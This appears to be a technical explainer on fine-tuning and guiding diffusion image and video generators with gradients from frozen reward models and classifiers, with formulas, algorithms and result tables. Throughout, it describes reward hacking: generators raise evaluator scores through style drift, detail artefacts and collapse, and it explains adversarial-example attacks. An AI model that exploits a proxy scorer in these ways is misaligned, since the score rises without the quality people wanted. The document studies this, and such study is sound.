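# Training and steering generators with gradients from a frozen learned evaluator, and how they come to exploit it

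## How a gradient passes through a frozen evaluator

Developers often want a generative model's outputs, such as images, text or molecules, to have a quality that the original training did not aim at. One way to get it is to score the outputs with a second model, compute the derivative of the score, and change the first model in the direction that raises the score. The *generator* is the model or procedure that makes the outputs. The *evaluator* is a learned model, such as a classifier or a reward model (which predicts human preferences), that assigns each output a score. The *true objective* is the quality that the evaluator's developers wanted to measure but could not compute, such as whether people would like an image. An evaluator is *frozen* when its weights do not change while the generator is being optimised.

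The arrangement matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, because alignment work often uses a learned scorer in place of human judgement. Where the two disagree, the optimisation follows the scorer. In *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) call the reward model an imperfect proxy and warn that optimising too hard against it can lead to exploitation of its quirks. *Exploitation*, which much of the literature calls reward hacking or over-optimisation, means a rise in the evaluator's score without a matching rise in the true objective.

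### The chain rule with fixed weights

Suppose the generator multiplies its input z by a trainable weight θ to produce x = θz, and the evaluator scores that output as r = 3x. With z = 2, the chain rule gives dr/dθ = (dr/dx)(dx/dθ) = 3 × 2 = 6. The evaluator's weight of 3 stays fixed, and training changes only θ. If θ starts at 0.5, the output is 1 and the score is 3. One step of gradient ascent with step size 0.1 raises θ to 1.1, the output to 2.2 and the score to 6.6.

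Freezing the evaluator only stops the optimiser from updating its weights. If the weight in this example were trainable, the optimiser would use its derivative, dr/d(weight) = x = 1, to update it. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives from the last layer back to the first, still multiplies by the frozen weight, 3, on its way to θ. Freezing is easy to confuse with a *stop-gradient* operation, which treats a value as a constant and so blocks the gradient from passing back through it. A stop-gradient between x and r would make dr/dθ zero.

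Now suppose people like the output best at x = 4 and less and less beyond that. The gradient at x = 10 is still 6, and the next step still increases θ, because the calculation doesn't include people's preferences.

In a real system, x is an image with several hundred thousand colour values, and dr/dx becomes a vector ∇ₓr whose entries give the change in score per unit change in each value. This vector, the *reward gradient*, is all that the evaluator contributes. Developers can pass it back through the generator to update its weights (reward backpropagation), add it to the steps by which a pretrained generator makes an output (guidance), or use it to adjust a single input without training anything.

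### Diffusion sampling, as far as the gradient needs it

Most of the evidence on reward gradients comes from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε to give xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where σₜ = √(1 − αₜ²) grows with the noise level t. A network ε_θ receives xₜ, t and a context c, usually a text prompt, and learns to predict ε. Sampling starts from pure noise x_T and applies the network repeatedly at falling noise levels until a finished image remains, a sequence called the *denoising chain*. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses 50 steps.

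Rearranging the mixture gives a guess at the finished image from any point along the way, the *one-step clean estimate*:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)) / αₜ

(Many papers write √ᾱₜ where this formula has αₜ.) A common sampler, DDIM, computes this estimate at every step and mixes noise back in at the next lower level: xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ε_θ(xₜ, c, t). An evaluator can score the estimate before the chain has finished, but early estimates are poor. An error in the predicted noise enters x̂₀ multiplied by σₜ/αₜ, which is about 10 when αₜ = 0.1 and about 0.5 when αₜ = 0.9. Clark and colleagues point out that at high noise levels the estimates are blurry and lie outside the distribution of images on which an off-the-shelf evaluator is reliable.

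Stable Diffusion, the generator in much of this work, denoises a compressed array called the latent, and a separate decoder network turns the final latent into pixels. Because evaluators take pixels as input, the gradient travels from the score through the evaluator to the image, through the decoder to the latent, and through one or more denoising steps to the weights being trained. Clark and colleagues freeze the decoder as well as the evaluator, so their gradient passes through two fixed networks before it reaches those weights.

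Clark and colleagues train only a small addition to the denoiser. Low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA*, keeps a layer's original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes h = W₀x + BAx and training changes only A and B. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ has a million entries, while A and B together have 16,000 at an inner dimension of 8, which they use in their smaller runs. The main advantage of LoRA is that it saves memory. Because BA contains the whole effect of fine-tuning, one can also weaken that effect afterwards by scaling BA down.

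### The common image evaluators

Three of the four evaluators that recur in the experiments build on CLIP. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. An image's vector, called its embedding, lies close to the vector of a caption that fits the image.

The oldest of the four is the LAION aesthetic predictor, from the non-profit LAION, which compiles open data sets. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes its second version as a linear model on CLIP embeddings that predicts how people rated an image from 1 to 10. He tried deeper networks, some of which had slightly lower error, but kept the linear one because its rankings looked best to him. The implementation in pyiqa, a library of image-quality metrics, has five layers, but the code disables the non-linear functions between them, so the whole predictor is still linear. The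 gradient of the score with respect to the normalised embedding is therefore the same vector for every image, corresponding to the 3 in the example above, and any variation in the gradient between images comes from CLIP.

The other three learn from comparisons and take the prompt into account. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, and *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model of the same name. For each model, people saw images for the same prompt and chose between them or ranked them. If two images have scores s₁ and s₂, the model predicts that people prefer the first with probability exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), and training raises the probability of the choices people made. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The data don't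 determine how high the score climbs for images unlike any in the comparisons.

| Evaluator | Backbone | Human judgements in its data set | Reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor, V2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 with a linear head | Ratings of 428,632 images, about 60% of them from a photography competition site | No |
| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 798,090 choices over 433,760 images, from 57 contractors | Yes |
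| PickScore | CLIP-H, fine-tuned | 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users of a web app | Yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-and-text model | 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts, from trained annotators | Yes |

The count for the aesthetic predictor comes from an audit by Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*.

On the test set of Kirstain and colleagues, PickScore agrees with the user's choice 70.5% of the time. Human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind, agree 68.0% of the time. The aesthetic predictor scores 56.8%, the same as random guessing with ties allowed. Yet on the test set of Wu and colleagues, the same predictor scores 76.8%, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2 and 78.1% for agreement between two individual humans. The second test set probably contains easier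 pairs, because it compares images from nine very different generators, and Wu and colleagues find that human annotators also agree more when the two generators differ widely in quality.

These accuracies all describe photographs or images sampled from a generator, not images optimised to raise the score, which are the kind a reward gradient produces. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024) locates over-optimisation outside the limited region that a fixed data set covers. That outside region can be vast, and outputs from it can have a high predicted reward but a low genuine one. Newer evaluators widen the covered region. *HPSv3* (2025) adds real photographs and images from more recent generators such as FLUX.1-dev to the HPSv2 data. However, the added photographs are those that an aesthetic predictor scored in the top 10% of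 their category, so some of the old predictor's preferences have probably passed into the new data.

### Adversarial inputs and legible shortcuts

Image classification supplied the classic demonstration of what a gradient can find outside the covered region. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a trained classifier, left its weights as they were, and computed the gradient of its error J with respect to the image. They then moved every pixel value by the same tiny amount in whichever direction increased the error:

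x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a classifier labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon" although a person sees no change. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of such images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same formula raises the score of a chosen label if that label replaces the true one and the sign is reversed. This is a one-step version of optimising an input against a frozen scorer.

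Their explanation is that networks behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear score with 150,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01. Shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score changes it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 15. With random signs, the same shifts would mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.04. The gradient gives the right sign for all 150,000 shifts in one backward pass.

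An *adversarial input* is an input that was found by optimising the evaluator's score and whose score the true objective does not support. It need not be a small change to an existing input. The panda example was convincing because the change was small enough for everyone to agree that the picture still showed a panda, but a generator that starts from noise has no original image to stay close to.

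Evaluators also have systematic biases that are easy to see and describe. When Taylor and colleagues ran the aesthetic predictor on 81,444 artworks from the WikiArt collection, realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits scored highest. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. A generator can raise its score by drifting toward a favoured style, even without gradients. Clark and colleagues searched for prompts with access to the predictor's score, and the best one they found describes a beautiful oil painting with cinematic lighting and golden-hour light.

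Such a style is a legible shortcut. It correlated with high ratings in the training data, some people do like it, and anyone looking at a page of outputs will notice that they have all turned golden. The panda's perturbation is unrelated to anyone's taste and can't be spotted by looking at the image. Both can lead to exploitation, because the score can rise more than the quality does, but they call for different checks. Some cases fall in between. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that a standard classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The resulting animals kept the shape of a mouse but took on cat-like texture, so the label is wrong, but a person can see roughly why the classifier produced it.

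Freezing the evaluator makes such errors permanent, so an error that the optimiser reaches at step 100 raises the score just as much at step 10,000. Generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, also send a gradient from a scoring network into a generator, but their scorer, the discriminator, trains alongside the generator to tell its outputs from real data. If the generator produces an image with an undeserved high score, that image appears among the fakes in later batches, and the discriminator's updates lower its score. These updates also keep changing the generator's objective, which can make training unstable. Retraining the evaluator on the generator's outputs recovers part of the discriminator's advantage but requires new human judgements.

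### When a reward gradient exists

Every step between the thing being changed and the score must be differentiable. The score must be differentiable with respect to the output, and the output must be continuous so that it can change by a small amount. Computing the gradient also requires the evaluator's weights, which rules out a panel of human raters or a web service that returns only a number. Developers can sometimes make a non-differentiable step differentiable. Ordinary JPEG software is not differentiable, so Clark and colleagues rewrote the compression algorithm in a framework that computes derivatives, then trained a generator to make images that compress well. To remove people from pictures, they used an object detector's confidence scores. A count of detected people would not have worked, because it stays constant under small changes to the image and then jumps.

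Text does not meet the condition on outputs because tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model emits, are discrete. A slight change in the model's weights shifts the token probabilities a little but usually leaves the sampled text unchanged, so the derivative of the text with respect to the weights is zero nearly everywhere and undefined where a token flips. Developers therefore usually train language models with sampled rewards. They score a finished text, then make the tokens that led to it more or less likely. This requires the score and the text's likelihood, but not the evaluator's derivative. The alternative is a continuous relaxation, which replaces tokens with vectors that can vary smoothly. Diffusion-LM, which Lamba and colleagues describe, denoises random vectors into word embeddings, which allows gradient-based control of text. The system must still round each vector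 to an actual word, and the rounded text may not get the same score as the vectors.

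## Fine-tuning a diffusion model by reward backpropagation

Reward backpropagation fine-tunes the generator's own weights. One training step runs in this order:

1. Draw a text prompt c from a training set and an array of Gaussian noise x_T.
2. Run the denoising chain from x_T to the finished latent x₀.
3. Decode the latent into pixels.
4. Score the image, together with the prompt if the evaluator reads it.
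5. Backpropagate from the score through the frozen evaluator, the frozen decoder and one or more denoising steps to the LoRA weights.
6. Move the LoRA weights a small distance in the direction that raises the score.

The training set contains only prompts, because the generator makes the images and the evaluator scores them. It can be tiny. Clark and colleagues used the names of 45 common animals for their smaller runs, each of which made 2,000 updates on batches of four images and took about an hour and a half on four Google TPUv4 chips. When they trained a generator on those names to raise its HPSv2 score, it also applied the learned style to other subjects.

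### The objective and the algorithm

Training tries to maximise the average score over prompts and starting noise:

J(θ) = E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ]

Here θ are the trainable weights, "sample" is the whole denoising chain, and r includes the decoder. The DDIM sampler adds no randomness after x_T, so for a given prompt and starting noise, the image is a differentiable function of θ. Averaging the gradient of r over a small batch therefore estimates the gradient of J.

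Clark and colleagues call their method Direct Reward Fine-Tuning, or DRaFT. They wrote a single algorithm that covers it, two cheaper variants, and an earlier method called Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues published together with the ImageReward evaluator. The main difference between them is the step s at which a stop-gradient cuts the backward pass:

```
repeat:
    set s:  DRaFT: s = T      DRaFT-K: s = K
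            DRaFT-LV: s = 1   ReFL: s = random integer from 1 to m
    draw a prompt c and noise x_T
    for t = T, ..., 1:
        if t = s:  x_t ← stop_grad(x_t)
        x̂_0 ← (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / α_t
        if t = s and the method is ReFL:  x_0 ← x̂_0 and leave the loop
        x_{t−1} ← α_{t−1} x̂_0 + σ_{t−1} ε_θ(x_t, c, t)
    g ← ∇_θ r(x_0, c)
    if the method is DRaFT-LV, do n times:
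        draw fresh noise ε
        x_1 ← α_1 stop_grad(x_0) + σ_1 ε
        x̂_0 ← (x_1 − σ_1 ε_θ(x_1, c, 1)) / α_1
        g ← g + ∇_θ r(x̂_0, c)
    θ ← θ + η g
```

The last line adds the gradient, scaled by the step size η. The published algorithm instead has θ ← θ − ηg, which would minimise the reward, because it defines g as the reward's gradient. The accompanying text describes gradient ascent, so the minus sign is a mistake, probably carried over from the more common task of minimising a loss.

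### Memory and gradient checkpointing

Backpropagation needs the activations, or intermediate values, that every layer computed in the forward pass, and a 50-step chain runs the denoiser 50 times. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB of GPU memory, so the full chain would take about 1 TB. Training about 800,000 LoRA weights instead of the denoiser's roughly 800 million parameters halved this to around 500 GB.

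Gradient checkpointing reduced memory use to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU. The forward pass stores only the latent that enters each denoising step and discards the activations inside the network. When the backward pass reaches a step, the program reruns the denoiser on the stored latent to recover that step's activations, then discards them after use. This adds one forward pass for every step that the gradient crosses. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, the usual rule of thumb, differentiating all 50 steps takes as much compute as 200 forward passes (50 for sampling, 50 for the reruns and 100 for the backward passes). Differentiating only the last step takes about 52 and needs no checkpointing.

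Other methods also save memory. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists Adjoint Matching, which computes the gradient with the adjoint method from control theory, and several attempts to apply reward backpropagation to generators distilled to a few steps, whose chains are already short.

### Where to stop the gradient

Because every denoising step uses the same weights, the full gradient is a sum with one term per step:

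∇_θ r = Σₜ (∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ)ᵀ (∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁)ᵀ ∇r

The factor ∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ measures how the weights affect the output of step t when its input stays fixed. The factor ∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁ carries that effect through the later steps to the image. DRaFT keeps all T terms, and DRaFT-K keeps only those for the last K steps.

Like DRaFT-1, DRaFT-LV ("low variance") backpropagates through only the last denoising step. Generating an image takes 50 runs of the denoiser, so DRaFT-LV computes more than one gradient from each image. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, has the denoiser remove it, scores the result, and adds that gradient to the total. Clark and colleagues found that using two such copies per image made training about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1, for around 10% more compute.

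ReFL stops the denoising chain at a random late step and scores a one-step estimate of the clean image. Xu and colleagues chose the range of stopping steps by tracking ImageReward's scores for these estimates along a 40-step chain. Every estimate scored low up to step 15, the better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores separated good generations from bad ones. They therefore draw the stopping point from steps 30 to 40. To slow overfitting, they alternate the reward updates with ordinary denoising training on real image-caption pairs.

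The stop-gradient makes ReFL's derivative very simple. With xₜ held constant, the clean estimate depends on the weights only through the predicted noise, so

∇_θ r = −(σₜ/αₜ) (∂ε_θ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇r

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) derives a family of reward-based fine-tuning methods from one formula. In this derivation, ReFL is a special case that multiplies the evaluator's gradient by a scalar and passes it directly to the denoiser's output. VGG-Flow, another method in the family, also multiplies the gradient by the derivative of the clean estimate with respect to the noisy latent.

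Clark and colleagues compared the stopping points on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model, with HPSv2 as the evaluator and 10,000 training steps:

| Method | Steps the gradient crosses | HPSv2 score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT (K = 50) | 50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.3467 |
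| ReFL | 1, at a random late step | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, with re-noised copies | 0.3536 |

The exact gradient did worst, and all the methods had the same number of updates, so the extra computation it needs per update can't be the reason. But the table only ranks the methods by how well they raise HPSv2. Training DRaFT-1 on PickScore instead raised the HPSv2 score to 0.2875, a gain less than a quarter as large as that from training on HPSv2 directly.

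DRaFT-1's good result also conflicts with Xu and colleagues' reason for choosing a random step. They report that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, DRaFT-1 was the most stable setting, and it performed almost identically whether they capped the gradient's length at 0.001 or at 1,000. The instability may have come from another part of the ReFL set-up.

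### Exploding gradients

The factor ∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁ is a product of one matrix for each later step, which can grow very fast. If every step stretched the gradient by a factor of 1.2, the term for the first of 50 steps would be multiplied by about 7,600, whereas with K = 10 the largest multiplier would be about 5. Clark and colleagues found that the length of the gradient does explode as K increases. Gradient clipping, which caps this length, helped the 50-step version considerably but did not eliminate its disadvantage.

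The measured DRaFT-1 gradient is nearly orthogonal to the DRaFT-K gradient once K exceeds 30, yet DRaFT-1 raises the score faster than the full 50-step gradient does. This is odd because the 50-step gradient is the exact gradient of the batch's score, so a small step orthogonal to it should leave that score almost unchanged. A likely explanation is that the exploded terms are mostly noise, which points in a different direction for each batch and outweighs a smaller component that stays consistent across batches. That would also explain why clipping helps only partly, since it shortens the gradient without changing its direction.

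One-step training also changes what the generator does at earlier sampling steps. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching the trained LoRA weights on for only the last M steps of the chain and using the original generator before that. With M = 2 the images barely changed, and substantial changes needed 10 to 20 steps. When they instead switched the LoRA weights on at the start and off later, they found that the early steps matter too. The denoiser is one network that takes the noise level as an input, so what it learns at the lowest noise level affects its predictions at all the others.

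### Reaching the earlier steps

Prabhudesai and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about K. Their method, AlignProp, correctly minimises the negative of the reward. When they backpropagated through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image whatever the prompt. But they worried that a short, fixed K would train only what the late steps control. They deactivated the trained weights over different parts of the chain and found that the early steps mostly determine an image's content and the late steps its fine detail. AlignProp therefore draws K uniformly between 0 and 50 for each update, so the last steps contribute to nearly every update and the first steps to few.

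After 100 epochs with HPSv2 as the evaluator, random K scored 0.330, K = 10 scored 0.314 and K = 1 scored 0.291 (all converted to the scale of the table above). Amazon Mechanical Turk workers preferred the image quality of AlignProp to that of ReFL 71.2% of the time.

*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compares all these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same settings, training each for two hours on four A100 GPUs. On HPSv2.1, a later version of the evaluator, AlignProp scored 34.0, DRaFT-10 37.6, DRaFT-LV 39.0 and the better of two ReFL variants 39.4. These results agree with the DRaFT ablation, although AlignProp's slower updates meant it completed fewer of them in the same time. The comparison doesn't resolve the conflict over K = 1 at an equal number of updates, which probably depends on settings such as the learning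 rate.

The same team's own method, DRTune, scored 40.6. It trains early steps without the long product of matrices. The denoiser receives its input through a stop-gradient (sg), so a sampling step becomes

xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ + bₜ ε_θ(sg(xₜ), t) + cₜε

where aₜ, bₜ and cₜ are fixed numbers that depend on the sampler. The gradient can now travel backwards only through the term aₜxₜ. At step t it equals the gradient at the image multiplied by a₁a₂…aₜ, which is a known number, so the program can skip any step it doesn't want to train. DRTune trains five of the 50, evenly spaced from a random start. The price is an approximation, because the gradient ignores how a change in an early latent alters the noise that the denoiser predicts later. (The printed DRTune algorithm has the same minus sign as DRaFT's and needs the same correction.)

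Wu and colleagues independently confirm that the gradient explodes. Without the stop-gradient, its length rises rapidly from about K = 15, and 50-step DRaFT fails to optimise at all in their set-up. Adding the stop-gradient allows DRaFT to train and lets AlignProp reach a similar score in about half as many iterations.

The benefit of training early steps is clearest with a reward for mirror symmetry, which compares an image with its reflection. The other methods ended with an asymmetry between 0.73 and 0.78, while DRTune reached 0.055. Symmetry depends on the image's layout, which is determined early in the chain and can't be rearranged by changes to the last few steps.

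A generator can still exploit the evaluator when its gradients don't explode. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) gives the gradient a shortcut past most of the denoising chain, and tentatively attributes the method's performance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to milder gradient explosion. Over-optimisation still made its outputs less diverse. The generators that Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic predictor produced better images for a while, then collapsed to very similar, high-scoring ones. A more efficient optimiser reaches this collapse sooner. Of the remedies Clark and colleagues tried afterwards, scaling down the LoRA weights worked best.

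### Training a generator against an image classifier

The algorithm does not require the evaluator to measure quality. To produce the cat-textured mice described earlier, Clark and colleagues used ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet photos, and set the reward to the log-probability it assigned to the label "cat". The prompts asked for a mouse, a dog or a bear. Since the classifier's weights and the prompts were fixed, training could raise the reward only by changing the images the generator produced for those prompts.

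The dogs and bears changed in the same way as the mice. The team takes this as evidence that the classifier relies more on texture than on shape, a bias that earlier work had found by other means. People recognize a mouse largely by its outline, so the reward rose without the pictures looking correspondingly more like cats to them.

This experiment and the altered panda photograph both optimise an image against a fixed classifier. Here, however, the gradient adjusts a small set of LoRA weights that are used for every starting noise, and the denoiser had already learned what pictures look like. It is presumably easier for such a generator to change an animal's fur than to compute a separate imperceptible pattern for each image. The evidence is qualitative, consisting of sample images for three prompts, but it shows that a developer can use reward backpropagation to find out what an evaluator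 responds to. Pushing other rewards too far revealed similar gaps. A generator trained to make images that compress badly filled them with fine texture, and drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

### SRPO and the case against late-step training

The experiments so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger open model, and argues that training only the late steps encourages exploitation. Three versions of the model were trained on PickScore, using the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, the least noisy quarter (the late steps), or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three images and marked the worst one if any looked oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked the late-step version much more often than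 the others. This fits the finding that late steps control fine detail, because the errors of the common evaluators often concern colour and smoothness.

Training early steps with a one-step estimate normally fails because the estimate is so poor. The team's solution, Direct-Align, is to begin with a finished image x₀ and add noise ε that the program remembers. It then removes most of that noise exactly and leaves only a small share, Δσ, to the denoiser:

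x̂₀ = (xₜ − Δσ ε_θ − (σₜ − Δσ) ε) / αₜ = x₀ + (Δσ/αₜ)(ε − ε_θ)

At αₜ = 0.1, the ordinary estimate multiplies the denoiser's error by about 10. With Δσ = 0.025, one of the paper's example values, the factor is 0.25, so the evaluator receives a nearly clean image even from a very noisy latent. Training also gives late steps less weight.

The full method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), changes the reward as well. HPSv2 and PickScore compare an image's embedding f(x) with the embedding of the prompt. SRPO scores the same image under two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted phrase in front, such as "realistic photo", and one with an unwanted phrase. If C₁ and C₂ are the two text embeddings, the reward is

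r = f(x)ᵀ(C₁ − C₂)

If an image feature such as a reddish tint raises the score equally under both prompts, its contribution to the gradient cancels out. This can remove only the biases that the two prompts share.

All the methods in the table below trained on HPSv2.1. The last three columns give the percentage of images that human raters judged "excellent", over 500 prompts with five raters each.

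| Method | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no fine-tuning | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Direct-Align with the plain score | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

The three methods that maximised the plain score raised it but lowered the overall rating, though only slightly for DRaFT-LV. SRPO left the score where it was and raised the ratings several times over. Direct-Align with the plain score did worse than no fine-tuning, so reaching the early steps was not enough by itself, and most of SRPO's improvement seems to come from the relative reward. The comparison somewhat favours SRPO, because the team had steered it toward realism, which the raters then judged, and used its own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. SRPO also trains quickly,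 taking 10 minutes on 32 GPUs.

### Use in large image and video models

Reports from ByteDance describe the same kind of training in commercial models. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) directly optimises a Chinese-English image generator against several reward models, using a method similar to ReFL. One reward model scores how well the image matches the prompt, another scores its aesthetics, and a third scores how well it renders text and is used only for prompts that ask for text. The developers fine-tuned the denoiser together with its text encoder, and kept training stable through their choice of learning rate and denoising step and by averaging the weights over time.

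*Seedance 1.0* (2025) applies the approach to video. It reports that directly maximising a combination of rewards was more efficient and effective than DPO, PPO and GRPO, which do not use the reward models' gradients. Training alternates between the generator and the reward models over several rounds. The reward models are frozen during each round but can learn from the generator's new outputs before the next one. The paper reports that this was more stable than updating the reward models continuously.

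In *RewardDance*, another ByteDance team (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned generators with ReFL against much larger evaluators. These were vision-language models (language models that also accept images) with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The reward is the probability that the evaluator answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better than a reference image. With larger evaluators, the rewards of different outputs stayed more varied late in training, which the team interprets as resistance to exploitation. This variety suggests that the generator has not collapsed to one kind of image, but it is only indirect evidence about quality.

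*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses no preference data. Its evaluator is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a frozen, off-the-shelf vision-language model, and its generator is Wan2.1-1.3B, an open video model. A language model turns each caption into questions about whether the video matches the text, obeys physics and looks good. Qwen writes reference answers beforehand, each a "yes" followed by a short explanation. For the questions about physics and looks, it writes them given a real video with the same caption. The reward is the average log-probability that Qwen assigns to the words of the reference answers when given the generated video. The words are fixed and only their probabilities change, so the reward is differentiable even though the answers are text. The gradient passes from these probabilities to the frames, then through a lightweight decoder into the last K denoising steps.

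Diffusion-DRF raised the generator's score on VBench-2.0, a suite of automatic video tests, from 52.99 to 55.38. Training on VideoAlign, a reward model built from human preferences, raised it to 53.55, and training on PickScore lowered it to 49.62. PickScore also halved the suite's measure of diversity, from 58.6 to 29.5, while Diffusion-DRF raised it to 64.4. In a blind comparison of how well videos matched their prompts, people preferred the generator trained with Diffusion-DRF 29% of the time and the original 17%, and called the rest ties.

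Optimising against a general-purpose model without limit was unsafe even though the model was frozen. Training with questions about only one of the three topics left the score below the original generator's, which suggests that any single topic is easy to exploit. Asking about all three gave the best result, but the gain over the original generator vanished when the real reference videos were missing or mismatched. Even the full method collapses after about 3,000 training steps.

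## Guiding sampling with a frozen classifier's gradient

Guidance adds the evaluator's gradient to the denoising steps without any training, so a user can adjust the evaluator's influence or remove it for each image. In the original version, classifier guidance, the evaluator is an image classifier and its score is the log-probability of the desired label. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used it in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* to outperform generative adversarial networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

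### From Bayes' rule to a changed noise prediction

Let y be the wanted label, such as "corgi". Bayes' rule gives the density of noisy images that belong to this class:

p(xₜ | y) = p(xₜ) p(y | xₜ) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to xₜ removes p(y), which does not depend on the image:

∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The diffusion literature calls the gradient of a log-density a "score", which is unrelated to the number an evaluator assigns to an image. In those terms, the conditional score is the unconditional score plus the classifier's gradient. The trained denoiser already supplies the unconditional part, because ∇ log p(xₜ) ≈ −ε_θ(xₜ, t)/σₜ. Multiplying the whole equation by −σₜ, and adding a scale s that sets the strength of the guidance, gives a changed noise prediction:

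ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − s σₜ ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The sampler then runs as usual with ε̂ in place of ε_θ. (Dhariwal and Nichol's printed algorithm for DDIM lists s among its inputs but leaves it out of this formula.)

Suppose an image has a single colour value, xₜ = 1, at a noise level with αₜ = 0.8 and σₜ = 0.6. The denoiser predicts noise of 0.5, and the classifier's gradient is also 0.5, so a higher colour value would make the label more probable. Without guidance, the one-step clean estimate is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.875. If the next level has αₜ₋₁ = 0.96 and σₜ₋₁ = 0.28, the DDIM step gives 0.96 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.98. With a guidance scale of s = 1, the noise prediction falls to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, the clean estimate rises to 1.1, and the step gives 1.112. With s = 3, the step gives 1.376.

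Samplers that add fresh noise at each step draw xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. For these samplers, Dhariwal and Nichol approximate the classifier's log-probability near μ by a linear function with gradient g. Multiplying the Gaussian by the exponential of that function moves its mean to μ + Σg, or μ + sΣg with the scale s, and leaves its covariance unchanged. The approximation holds if the log-probability curves little over the width of one step. It may fail even for small steps if the classifier's gradient changes sharply between neighbouring images.

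### What a scale above 1 does

Multiplying the gradient of log p(y | x) by s is the same as raising p(y | x) to the power s. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, guidance at s = 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.5. At s = 10 the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A large scale therefore concentrates the samples on images the classifier labels most confidently and reduces their variety.

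Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect with several metrics. The Inception score and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) both use Inception, another network trained to classify images. The Inception score is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the images cover many classes. FID measures how much the statistics of Inception's internal features differ between generated and real images, so lower is better. They also measured precision, the share of generated images that fall within the region real images occupy, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the region generated images occupy.

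| Generator, ImageNet 256 × 256 | Scale | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | no guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | no guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
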